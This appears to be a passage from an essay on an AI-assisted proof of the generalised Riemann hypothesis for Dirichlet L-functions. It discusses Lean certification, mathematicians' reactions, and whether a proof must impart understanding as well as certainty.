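For some purposes, it is enough to know that a theorem is true. Large parts of number theory and some results in computing depend on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to other functions. Alpöge's proof covers a family of these called Dirichlet L-functions. One consequence is a version of the Miller–Rabin prime test that needs no random choices. To test a number n, it tries every base up to 2(ln n)², which is around 4,000 bases for a 20-digit number, and it never reports a composite number as prime. A programmer can rely on this test without knowing why the theorem is true.

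Even these users have to read the statement carefully, because some results depend on the hypothesis for functions outside the Dirichlet family, which Alpöge's theorem doesn't cover.

Many mathematicians want a proof to provide understanding as well as certainty. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* describes proofs as "imparting understanding" and giving the highest degree of certainty. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, accepted that AI could now solve major problems. But they argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Thurston had taken a similar view in his essay on proof and progress. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him as measuring mathematicians'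 success by whether their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics.

The Riemann proof divided opinion for this reason. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told reporters that he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof had come from AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand, as Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reports.

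Alpöge wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts that Claude had worked out, and that his own account of them "might make zero sense". De Toffoli's account of justification would require him to be able to answer every challenge to the proof, which he could not yet do. But unlike her imaginary Gianna, who has only hunches, he gave other people a complete argument that they could inspect with their own software.

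On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof of the Riemann hypothesis after almost 12 years of work without AI. Conrad, who had supervised his doctorate, found it credible and saw no major gaps. Masullo said the paper was not ready for submission. Readers can ask him what he meant by any step, but they will have to check the argument by hand.

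Understanding has practical value as well. In August 2026, before the Riemann proof, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but made progress on a related problem about the zeta function. According to Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Youness Lamzouri confirmed the result in a different, more intuitive way, then discovered something new about the distribution of primes. A certificate alone would not have shown him what to work on next. People who understand why a theorem is true may also see whether the same method will work on another problem.

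Certification may have helped mathematicians explain Alpöge's theorem, because once they knew it was true, they no longer had to look for a fatal error. Within days, Rubinstein published a 15-step outline of the argument. The argument connects prime numbers with elliptic curves, which come from a different part of number theory. One of the main ideas is to construct objects that must be divisible by something large but cannot themselves be large. In the simplest case, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 in size must be 0.

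Other people have written out the whole proof in prose, including versions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. Root.cz reports that AI did much of the work on these two and that nobody has yet reviewed them fully and independently. A team in Zagreb under Siniša Slijepčević used its own AI tools to produce another version, according to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*.

A certificate from Lean does not cover these explanations, just as it does not cover DeDeo and Duede's informal proof that there is no largest prime. An AI-written account could misdescribe a step of the Lean proof, or give a plausible reason that isn't the one the proof uses. Readers would have to find such mistakes themselves, in more than a thousand pages of confident prose about a theorem they already know to be true.
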